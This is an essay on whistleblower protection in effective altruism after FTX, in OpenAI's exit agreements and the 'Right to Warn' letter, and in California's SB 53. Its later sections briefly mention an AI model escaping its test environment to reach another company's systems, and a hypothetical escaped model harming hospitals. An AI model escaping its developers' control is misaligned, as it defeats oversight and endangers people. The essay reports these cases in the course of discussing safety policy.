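# Whistleblower protection as an epistemic norm in effective altruism and AI companies

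## Why insiders' reports matter, and what effective altruism tried after FTX

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they know of from inside an organisation, whether to managers, the authorities or the public. In retaliation, an employer can dismiss them, a funder can stop their grants, and people across a whole field can decline to work with them. Whistleblower protection consists of the laws, contract terms, policies and customs intended to prevent such retaliation.

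Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, with its own charities, funders and online forums, that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. By 2022 its most celebrated donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Prominent people in EA had taken his money and vouched for him, and some had heard warnings about him four years before the collapse. People in the movement have argued ever since about whether they should have known, and whether they would have known more if speaking up had been safer. Seen this way, whistleblower protection is a matter of fairness to employees and also an epistemic norm, a shared expectation about how a group should gather, share and weigh information.

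### How much silence is worth

A donor who has heard nothing bad about a charity should be more or less reassured depending on what happens to employees who report problems. When insiders can report safely, most serious problems come out, so silence is fairly good evidence that a charity has none. But if reporting ends careers, silence could also mean that employees are afraid to speak. A little punishment is enough to cause this fear, because people who saw what happened to one colleague will keep their own worries to themselves, which is known as a chilling effect.

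The numbers in this example are invented, but they give a rough idea of how much a report, or the lack of one, should change a donor's estimate. Of 1,000 organisations, 50 (5%) hide serious wrongdoing. With good protection, insiders report 80% of the real cases, and 2% of the clean organisations face a false report. There are then 40 true reports and 19 false ones, so a donor who hears a report should put the chance of wrongdoing at 40 in 59, or about 68%. Of the 941 organisations that nobody reports, only 10 are bad, so a donor who hears no report should lower the estimate from 5% to about 1%. The rest of the table uses the same arithmetic with other rates.

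| | Real cases that insiders report | Clean organisations that draw a false report | Chance of wrongdoing after silence | Chance of wrongdoing after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | 80% | 2% | about 1% | about 68% |
| Retaliation | 10% | 0.2% | about 4.5% | about 72% |
| Careless rewards | 80% | 10% | about 1% | about 30% |

Retaliation makes the few reports that do arrive slightly more credible, since people rarely risk serious harm to themselves to tell a lie. But only about seven reports arrive, and 45 of the 993 organisations without one are bad, so the donor learns almost nothing from silence. Worse, a donor who wrongly assumes that staff are free to speak will think a quiet organisation has a 1% chance of being bad, when the true figure is 4.5%.

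Rewarding reports carelessly causes the opposite problem by making them less reliable. The absence of a report is still informative, but 95 of the 135 reports are false, so the donor needs a second, independent report to raise the estimate to about 77%.

The arithmetic doesn't account for what happens to a report after it is made. This matters a great deal in the FTX case because insiders did make reports.

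### What people knew about Bankman-Fried

Before FTX, Bankman-Fried started the crypto trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central charities. EA donors provided the first funding, and most of the early staff came from the movement. TIME, in *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), reconstructed what went wrong from documents and interviews with seven people. In April 2018, four executives confronted Bankman-Fried. They had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. They offered to buy him out. When he refused, the management team left along with roughly half of the 30 employees. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on the firm, had to leave the United States.

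Around the same time, according to TIME, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to three senior figures: Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded CEA; Nick Beckstead, who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's largest funder. People familiar with those talks said the leaders played the concerns down as an ordinary startup quarrel. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) had already reported, citing one person with knowledge of the discussions, that CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical business practices in 2018 and took no action. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of CEA's American arm until 2019.

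One early Alameda employee, who kept quiet, told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in EA discouraged people from criticising him, particularly if they hoped to work at an EA organisation later. Another recalled him boasting that the movement's leaders would take his word over theirs. Ben West (2023), in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, described something milder. West had quit Alameda in the same exodus and did not like Bankman-Fried, but his severance terms did not forbid criticism, and he told prospective recruits not to join, with Bankman-Fried's knowledge. So fear for their prospects in the movement kept people quiet, rather than contracts, which would later silence people at OpenAI.

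The people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 had evidence of poor accounting and, by their account, of dishonesty. None of them told TIME that they had warned of specific crimes. Prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019, the year FTX opened and after these people had left, so nobody could have reported the theft of customers' deposits in 2018. The evidence they did have was a reason to think a later fraud more likely, and the argument since has largely been about how much more likely.

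According to MacAskill's (2024) *Personal reflections on FTX*, the warnings from people who left Alameda were later discounted. They had expected Alameda to fail, but it and FTX made enormous sums and attracted leading investors, which suggested that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of the critics seemed to agree, since some traded on FTX and others advised the charitable fund or accepted its grants. One former employee later wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat". A friend of Mac Aulay's had told TIME that MacAskill threatened her. MacAskill said that he did not remember doing so and that Mac Aulay did not think he had meant to intimidate her.

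This is a fair account of how sensible people came to drop their doubts, but Alameda's profits were evidence only against the prediction that it would go broke, not against the charge that its founder lied, since a fraud also looks successful until it fails. Commenters under MacAskill's post made related points. One noted that people who stayed friendly with FTX stayed close to its money, so their friendliness proved little. Another had separate worries in late 2021, and at one point put the yearly risk that customers would lose funds at 10%, though from hacking or bad investments rather than fraud. That commenter tried to get others to discuss these worries but found them busy, uninterested or nervous about sharing sensitive information. One person who did hear the full list had later forgotten most of it.

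Another commenter asked whether it had been anyone's job to collect such information. Someone replied that they had gone to CEA's community health team, which handles complaints within the movement, and found it understaffed. Someone else thought that team had never been responsible for judging whether a business was sound.

### Cremer's list and the reform project

Carla Zoe Cremer's proposal for something better, *EA Structural Reforms*, was already circulating. Cremer, a researcher and critic of how EA governed itself, at first meant the list only for funders. The draft is undated, but it responds to comments on a December 2021 forum post, and by November 2022 people were describing it as several months old, so she wrote it before FTX collapsed.

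Cremer divided the ideas into those she was fairly sure of and those that needed more study, with whistleblower protection at the top of the first group. She wanted schemes offering "legal, financial and social support" to members of EA organisations who come forward with information in the public interest, and a full-time hire to work out how to implement such ideas. Several of her other proposals bear on the same problem. She wanted each EA institution to halve its reliance on EA money within five years, which would also have reduced any one funder's power to punish. A yearly "forum of concerns" would have let members vote on the most pressing worries, with a central organisation promising in advance to address the top few. She was less sure about creating a separate foundation to pay for investigative journalism about EA.

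After FTX collapsed, people discussed the list again on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The whistleblower item drew more support than most, certainly more than collective votes on funding. But even sympathetic readers worried that a complaints office could end up passing the names of dissenters to the managers they had complained about.

*Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) was the nearest thing to an official response. Julia Wise, of CEA's community health team, did most of the work. She interviewed about 20 people in six countries and read nearly everything the forum had published on reform over the past year. The project took roughly two person-months. It found few clear wins, because most ideas seemed promising to some thoughtful people and harmful on balance to others. Wise and colleagues listed larger jobs they had no capacity for,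 including more staff to investigate suspect organisations and a full inquiry into the links between EA and FTX. They also regretted the project's first name, "EA reform taskforce", as too grand. A commenter on the June progress report, *Update on project on reforms at EA organizations* (2023), doubted the project's impartiality because Wise was also on the community health team. The worry is reasonable, since one of the questions is whether complaints to that team lead to action.

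### What the law leaves out

The part of the project that dealt with whistleblowers is a short guide, *Resource on whistleblowing and other ways of escalating concerns* (Wise, 2023), which lists where someone can take a concern. Inside the organisation, they can go to managers, human resources or finance staff, or the board. Outside it, they can go to funders, the community health team, government agencies or journalists, or publish the concern openly. They can also tell services that direct people to organisations, such as the 80,000 Hours job board, which sometimes declines to list openings at places it has heard concerns about. The guide also describes the risks of reporting. One person who had investigated corruption elsewhere told Wise that a corrupt department may welcome an internal report because it then knows whom to fire.

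More useful still is the list of things that, as far as Wise could tell, none of the whistleblowing laws she examined protects:

- reports about problems outside the types the law names
- reports about organisations the person does not work for
- complaints by people who are not employees or workers, such as interns and volunteers
- disclosure to the public or the press
- the chance of working for other employers in the field
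- the chance of getting grants, except perhaps where the grantmaker was the employer
- reputation in the community

(On the press the list is slightly too bleak for Britain, where the law does protect some wider disclosures under strict conditions.)

Gaps like these exist in every industry, but they do more harm in a small one. An engineer who falls out with one large manufacturer can usually find another, and the law mostly covers that one employer. In EA, a researcher may live on short grants from one or two funders, not be on any payroll, and learn of trouble at a neighbouring charity through friends. If the funder hears that this person is difficult and rejects their next application, nobody can show why, and there is no dismissal to challenge at a tribunal.

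Almost all of the Alameda warnings fell outside existing legal protections. The people who gave them had left or were leaving the firm, they spoke to charity leaders and funders rather than an employer or regulator, and much of what they said was about one man's character. The employee who stayed silent did so to protect future job prospects in the movement, a concern also on Wise's list. Better enforcement of existing law would not have helped any of them. Wise recognised this and wrote that retaliation against good-faith reports ought to damage an organisation's reputation within EA, but that how to put this into practice "is complicated".

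### What EA organisations changed

Most of the larger organisations already had a whistleblower policy on paper. Such policies are normal for charities, and the American tax authority asks about them on the annual return. GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommend charities to donors, published theirs.

The best-documented change is at Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that housed CEA, 80,000 Hours and about ten other projects when FTX fell. Zachary Robinson, who headed its American half, wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that the old whistleblowing policy lacked clear procedures and that some employees may not have known it existed. The new one is easier to find and names several contacts with differing degrees of involvement in EA, including a man and a woman. Staff can write to the boards anonymously, and those in Britain can get independent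 advice. The policy also warns that an investigation may be unable to proceed without revealing who complained. Robinson had seen no abuse of the system by staff, though some complaints from outsiders looked doubtful.

These are sensible improvements to the internal reporting channel, but over the same months Effective Ventures almost closed the external one. From November 2022, staff and board members needed central approval for any public statement about FTX. The lawyers feared that a careless remark would help the people suing on behalf of the bankrupt exchange. Managers relaxed the rule in stages from late December, but it had a chilling effect, and some staff still said little because they were scared or confused. Robinson did not know whether the rule had been a mistake, but was quite sure that it had made it much harder for the community to understand what had happened.

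The law firm Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Legal fees for this and related work exceeded $750,000. The conclusion is public, but Effective Ventures has not published the details, partly to protect the confidentiality of people who spoke to the investigators. Protecting sources has a real drawback here, because the public must take the evidence on trust. Many people also wanted to know how their leaders had interpreted the warnings, which is a broader question than the one the inquiry's conclusion answers.

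Effective Ventures let regular reminders about the policy lapse while it was winding down, and Robinson expected them to resume once CEA became independent. Independence has taken longer than planned. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a report on the previous year, describes CEA as still part of Effective Ventures. None of these changes amounts to the support scheme Cremer asked for, and none covers the grantee or the friend at a neighbouring charity.

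### Objections, and the Nonlinear dispute

These measures might not have caught the fraud. West thought that relying on people to notice warning signs was fragile, and preferred checks that run whether or not anyone is suspicious. Robinson doubted that even the stricter donor vetting now in place would have uncovered FTX's fraud. He thought that would have taken a financial audit. MacAskill thought that pooling opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but that it would have helped far more to know that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer.

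This seems right as an objection to trading rumours, but it has less force against protecting people who hold documents. The news story that started the run on FTX, on 2 November 2022, was based on a leaked Alameda balance sheet. Whether an insider or a hacker leaked it, the document led to a run that four years of misgivings had not. Ordinary employees can also see facts that donors can't, such as the lack of a board or a finance chief. Still, the executives who knew most about the missing money were taking part in the fraud, and no policy for honest whistleblowers would have led them to report it.

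False accusations are the more general worry. EA is small enough that one convincing, distressed accuser can wreck a reputation, and the people who hear complaints are seldom trained to weigh them. Part of the answer is that protecting an accuser does not require believing the accusation. An organisation can promise not to punish good-faith reports and still investigate them sceptically. But the accused may not defend themselves well. In a November 2024 addition to *Julia_Wise's Quick takes*, a thread begun in 2021, Wise described often hearing in private that some public claim about an organisation was untrue. The people telling her knew the organisation but were too busy with other work to write a correction and get it cleared. Silence from the accused is therefore weak evidence that an accusation is true.

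Offering money for reports makes the problem worse, as the last row of the table suggests. American regulators can pay large rewards for tips about financial fraud because they pay only after a successful enforcement action, when an official has already tested the claim. Wise pointed out that EA cares about a much wider range of harms, and that it is far from clear who would qualify for a reward or how to run such a scheme. A more modest scheme would cover only what a good-faith reporter loses, such as salary during a job search, which removes most of the incentive to invent claims. Wise leaned towards informal help among friends, arguing that people find it easier to judge an actual case than to promise money in advance. But someone deciding whether to report needs that promise beforehand.

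These problems led to a public dispute in autumn 2023 over Nonlinear, a small organisation that supported AI safety projects. In September Ben Pace, who helped run the discussion site LessWrong, published a long post based largely on the accounts of two former staff, who were given pseudonyms. They described poor pay, living and travelling with their employers while working for them, and fear of the consequences of criticising the organisation. Pace paid them $5,000 each after they had told him their stories. (Wise's guide mentions, without names, a writer who paid two former staff for their efforts in raising problems.) Pace published the post even though Nonlinear had asked for another week to assemble its evidence and one of its founders had threatened to sue for libel.

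Nonlinear replied in December with a long rebuttal and a large file of messages and records. It called the central accusations false or misleading. It argued that a fair figure for pay would include the housing, travel and living costs it had covered. It also complained that Pace could have checked many of the claims if he had waited a few days. Readers who had considered the matter settled in September had to reconsider it.

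The payment is probably the lesser problem. The two had already spoken, so the money did not buy their first accounts, although the next person with a grievance may now expect to be paid. Whether to wait the week is harder to judge. Waiting can expose sources to pressure, including libel threats, which an employer's whistleblower policy does little about. But because there was no wait, thousands of people formed a view of Nonlinear before seeing its side. Someone both parties trusted could have read both sets of documents in private first. In a November summary, published between the accusation and the reply, Wise and colleagues listed such investigators among the things the movement needed but they could not supply.

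## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024

The people who kept quiet about Alameda mostly feared for their prospects in the movement. Staff leaving OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, stood to lose money they had already earned if they refused to sign a contract never to criticise the company. Few outsiders knew about the contract until May 2024, when Kelsey Piper described its terms in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024).

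### What departing staff had to sign

New staff at OpenAI signed a confidentiality agreement, which forbade them from revealing the company's non-public information. When they left, they received a general release. People who sign such a release ordinarily just give up legal claims against their employer, but OpenAI's included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them from criticising the company even with publicly available facts. It also forbade them from acknowledging that the non-disparagement agreement existed.

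People signed to keep their vested equity. Much of the pay at OpenAI came as share-like units that vested over time, and employees usually think of vested units as already theirs. The separation letter gave people 60 days to sign the release or lose their units, but they often had less time. A second Vox report by Piper described two cases in which the paperwork expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer.

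One former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. OpenAI then stopped talking about cancelling his units and told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which shareholders in a private company can sell their shares. He would have kept units worth a great deal on paper but been unable to sell them.

The non-disparagement agreement suppressed less criticism than it might seem. Beth Barnes, who signed one when she left OpenAI and went on to run METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that the confidentiality agreement already covered whatever people had learned inside, so the extra clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. In remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI #8* (2024), Barnes gave more weight to confidentiality and to the informal power of AI companies, which can collaborate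 less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on the staff. Even so, former employees' opinions are useful evidence, and because the agreement was secret, outsiders had no reason to suspect that it might explain their silence.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years working on forecasting and governance, and refused to sign the exit agreement. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites news reports that valued the equity at stake at $1.7 million to $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was about 85% of his family's net worth. He was not yet sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be able to say it later. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first day.

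### May 2024

Kokotajlo disclosed his refusal in a LessWrong comment on 11 May, and Piper's first report followed on 17 May. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. That may well be true, but if nearly everyone signed under the threat, OpenAI would seldom have had reason to carry it out.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the exit documents should never have contained the provision and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

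On 22 May Vox published documents that make these accounts hard to accept in full. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that holds staff equity. Those papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Chief executives sign long legal papers without reading every clause, so Altman's signature shows that he approved these powers but not that he knew how his colleagues were using them. Kwon's letter is harder to excuse this way. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 a former employee, Todor Markov, told a federal court that Altman had lied about what he knew. Markov was one of twelve former staff asking to be heard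 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so this is a critic's unproven accusation.

By the time of the second report, OpenAI was dropping non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also promised to release former staff from their non-disparagement obligations unless those obligations were mutual. Some of the emails that followed released the recipient, but in others OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes noted that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal force of an email unclear. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was free to criticise the company but apparently still barred from mentioning that the agreement had existed, and had to ask for permission to disclose it.

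Outsiders therefore had difficulty telling how many former employees were free to criticize OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post co-written by Adam Scholl, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed and found only five who had publicly reported their release. The list of former staff included people who now evaluated or regulated AI, among them the head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Piper was confident that the release was wide. She had been in touch with about six former employees beforehand, and all later told her that OpenAI had released them. Her small check is better evidence than the count of public statements, since most people have little reason to announce their release.

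OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers and did not promise to let critics sell. It said that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

Some insiders thought the agreements had also broken the law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces rules against contracts that discourage people from reporting to regulators. In July 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had required staff to waive federal whistleblower rights. This charge differed from the one in Vox, because a former employee who cannot criticise a company in public may still be free to talk to the government.

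The whistleblowers stayed anonymous. Associated Press, in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, reported that their letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July, reached the press through the office of Senator Chuck Grassley. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping staff from making legally protected disclosures. He asked what OpenAI had changed and how many employees had sought its permission to give information to federal authorities. Five other senators had written to Altman in July. AIWI found no public sign that the SEC had acted on the complaint. The agency usually investigates in private, so it may have looked into the matter and found nothing, or it may never have looked.

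### The letter and its four principles

Some of the people involved had meanwhile asked for more than an end to OpenAI's exit agreements. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 4 June with 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former staff of OpenAI, and two were current or former staff of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. He said he had nothing to warn about and wanted to show that the demand did not concern OpenAI alone. The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

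The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the abilities and weaknesses of their systems and have little duty to share it. Insiders could disclose this information, but ordinary whistleblower protections centre on illegal activity, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own plan for testing its models for severe risks. If managers give a team too little time to test properly, the company has broken a public commitment but perhaps no law, and the team can report the problem only to the company.

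The letter contained no revelations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the press that day, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. The confidentiality agreements may explain why the charges were thin, but readers could not tell whether the signatories were holding back serious facts or had none to report.

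The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. William Saunders, a signatory, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* what sort of information each principle was meant to let people share.

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements against criticism over risks, or punish such criticism through vested equity. This covers opinions and public facts. OpenAI had already conceded most of it.
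2. Companies would provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Confidential information could then leave the management chain without becoming public. Saunders wanted every recipient to get a report at the same time, so that nobody could bury it. A phone line to a single director who could recognise the caller would not qualify. The independent organisation might tell the public that it had received several worrying reports on some issue, without giving the details.
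3. Companies would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. Plenty of confidential information has no value to a competitor. If managers say freely at work that they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions, an employee could repeat this outside without helping anyone to copy the system, yet a broad confidentiality agreement forbids it.
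4. Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Here even trade secrets could come out, if they bore on the danger. It gives employees something to fall back on when a company builds a poor reporting process, or none.

### The dispute over going public

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories, in posts that Mowshowitz reproduced, that the request for public disclosure was a serious error. He accepted that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but he thought this one would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will" and that leaks from leading AI companies could be dangerous. He would have supported a narrower request to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

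The signatories accepted limits on disclosure, so "carte blanche" overstates what they asked for. They agreed that people should reveal no more than necessary, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed they should use it first. The problem is that the letter does not define "adequate". The process had to include an independent organisation as well as the board and regulators, and if a company had not set up such a process, staff could go straight to the public. Saunders gave the example of a company that promises to answer within 30 days. An employee who hears nothing by then talks to a reporter, and keeps the confidential details to a minimum. A deadline helps when the company ignores a report, but it does not settle what happens when the company answers and the employee thinks the answer is wrong.

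Security is also a difficulty. Suppose an employee finds a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping people make weapons, and the company does nothing about it. The employee could say publicly that the safeguards fail without saying how, which would satisfy the letter's condition, but outsiders would have to take the claim on trust. Publishing the method would prove the claim but also give the method to attackers. Reporting to a regulator who could check the method in private would avoid both problems.

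Achiam also worried about candour inside the companies. He said staff had long talked freely in public about the dangers of AI, with their leaders' support, and were barred only from sharing confidential information. If colleagues feared disclosure, he argued, product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, a rival AI company, replied that product staff had sought out her ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people will tolerate a colleague who objects internally, but weaker evidence that they would be as open with one who might later go to a newspaper. If Achiam was right, the people best placed to recognise dangers would learn of fewer and so have less to report.

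Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his disputed dismissal from OpenAI suggests, if accurate, that raising concerns inside the company, even with the board, was not safe either. Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired before the letter appeared, had sent the board a memo about weak security. He said in an interview that the human resources department gave him a warning for it, and later told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI said it fired him because he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed the confidential parts first.

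Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the last went too far. He argued that no company's promise to tolerate leaks would be credible, and that in a true emergency people should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue such people or have them blackballed. The weakness of this position is that it relies on unusual courage. Hundreds of people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreement, and only a few are known to have refused.

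The better argument for the last principle is that it gives companies a reason to build the anonymous process. Saunders thought that if the other channels were fair and responsive, nobody should need to go public. That incentive justifies some fallback, though probably not one that leaves each employee to judge whether the company's process is good enough. Legislators can instead name an outside recipient and define which disclosures qualify, as several later bills try to do.

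### What the companies did

OpenAI's spokeswoman answered the letter by welcoming "rigorous debate" and pointing to an anonymous Integrity Line that had opened in April, without committing the company to the four principles. Google declined to comment.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. During a public discussion in July 2024 about whether its severance agreements restricted criticism, an employee said they had read their own contract carefully and found no such restriction. But staff see a severance agreement only when they leave, so even an honest denial from a current employee was weak evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, then confirmed that some standard severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June and would not enforce the existing ones, and that anyone who had signed them was free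 to say so.

Removing these terms lets people speak, but it does not give them anywhere to take a concern. Most whistleblowers try their employer first. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2021 SEC report that found three-quarters of the people the agency had rewarded for tips had first raised the matter internally. The company's policy largely determines what happens to a concern raised internally.

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer one in January 2026. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) has a separate category for AI safety concerns. In an accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that staff may report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general, and that the policy forbids retaliation. Staff still may not disclose trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, a restriction that came up again in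 the dismissals of autumn 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies.

OpenAI's revised policy still falls well short of what the letter asked for. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and only "certain issues" may reach a committee of the board. No independent organisation receives the reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier policy because the lawyers who would defend the company against a complaint also ran the channels for making one, and those lawyers are still involved under the revised policy. AIWI also doubts whether the promise not to retaliate is legally binding.

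Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments, and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic has not released. It allows anonymous reporting and appears open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as employees.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, compared the companies in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), shortly before these two texts came out. The table gives some of its scores out of ten.

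| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Range of people protected | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of finding the policy | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Information on reporting outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The top companies scored almost the same, but they differed greatly in how much outsiders could check. OpenAI's policy was public, and the assessors marked it down for covering too few kinds of people. Anthropic's policy was private, and the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) drew partly on Anthropic's answers to a survey. The institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also keeps its policy private. According to AIWI, only OpenAI has published a full policy, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose little beyond having one. Google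 scored high despite a poor history. The institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts between Google managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

The Information reported that an AI company it did not name sent a cease-and-desist letter when AIWI campaigned for AI companies to release their policies.

None of these companies publishes results, such as how many reports it receives, what it does about them and how many of the people who made them have since left. By contrast, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The little evidence about practice inside AI companies comes from AIWI's interviews and an anonymous survey, which cannot show how common a view is. Many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. One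 person expected using it to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on how to report.

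## Whistleblower rules in AI legislation, 2024 to 2026

A company can rewrite its own reporting policy, so an employee with a concern also needs to know how the law protects against retaliation. In the United States, that protection depends largely on whether the reported conduct is illegal. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, no single federal statute protects whistleblowers. Government employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when it is legal. Employees of private companies rely on separate statutes that each cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. An older federal law does protect employees of government contractors who report such dangers, but it is unclear how much of a contractor's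 other work it covers. The "Right to Warn" signatories were complaining about the lack of protection for private employees who report dangers that are legal.

A hypothetical case helps show how the new measures differ. An engineer at a large AI company learns that a team is testing a model's hacking skills without adequate monitoring, which no law requires. The engineer thinks the model could escape and damage several hospitals' computers, injuring perhaps a dozen people and costing $200 million. The scenario is plausible. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

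### California and New York

California's legislators first tried to fill the gap in 2024 with SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill. Its whistleblower section covered employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on severe risks, and required an anonymous internal reporting channel. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special protection only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes contractors, as well as a product engineer or accountant who happens to notice a problem. Other employees keep California's general protection for reporting violations of law, including violations of SB 53.

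Covered employees may report a breach of SB 53's safety rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of a kind listed in the law, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe there is such a breach or danger may report it even if they turn out to be wrong.

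The harm the engineer fears is well below both figures, so the danger clause does not help. The clause on breaches may offer more than it first appears to. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so staff can report a broken promise in the framework as a violation. This largely addresses the problem of broken safety commitments that Hilton raised in 2024, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If the engineer's company had promised to monitor such tests, a covered employee could safely report a failure to do so. But in the invented case no law is broken, so the framework must be silent on such tests, and SB 53 protects nobody.

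The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to act, but not reports to the press. Companies may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents protected reports, though this ban might not stop a clause against criticising the company to a journalist. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the reporter monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors other than those accused. The "Right to Warn" letter asked for a similar process that also included an independent organisation.

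Retaliation is hard to prove because managers rarely state their motives. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for a covered employee to win. The employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can also issue an early order against the company, and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to issue one.

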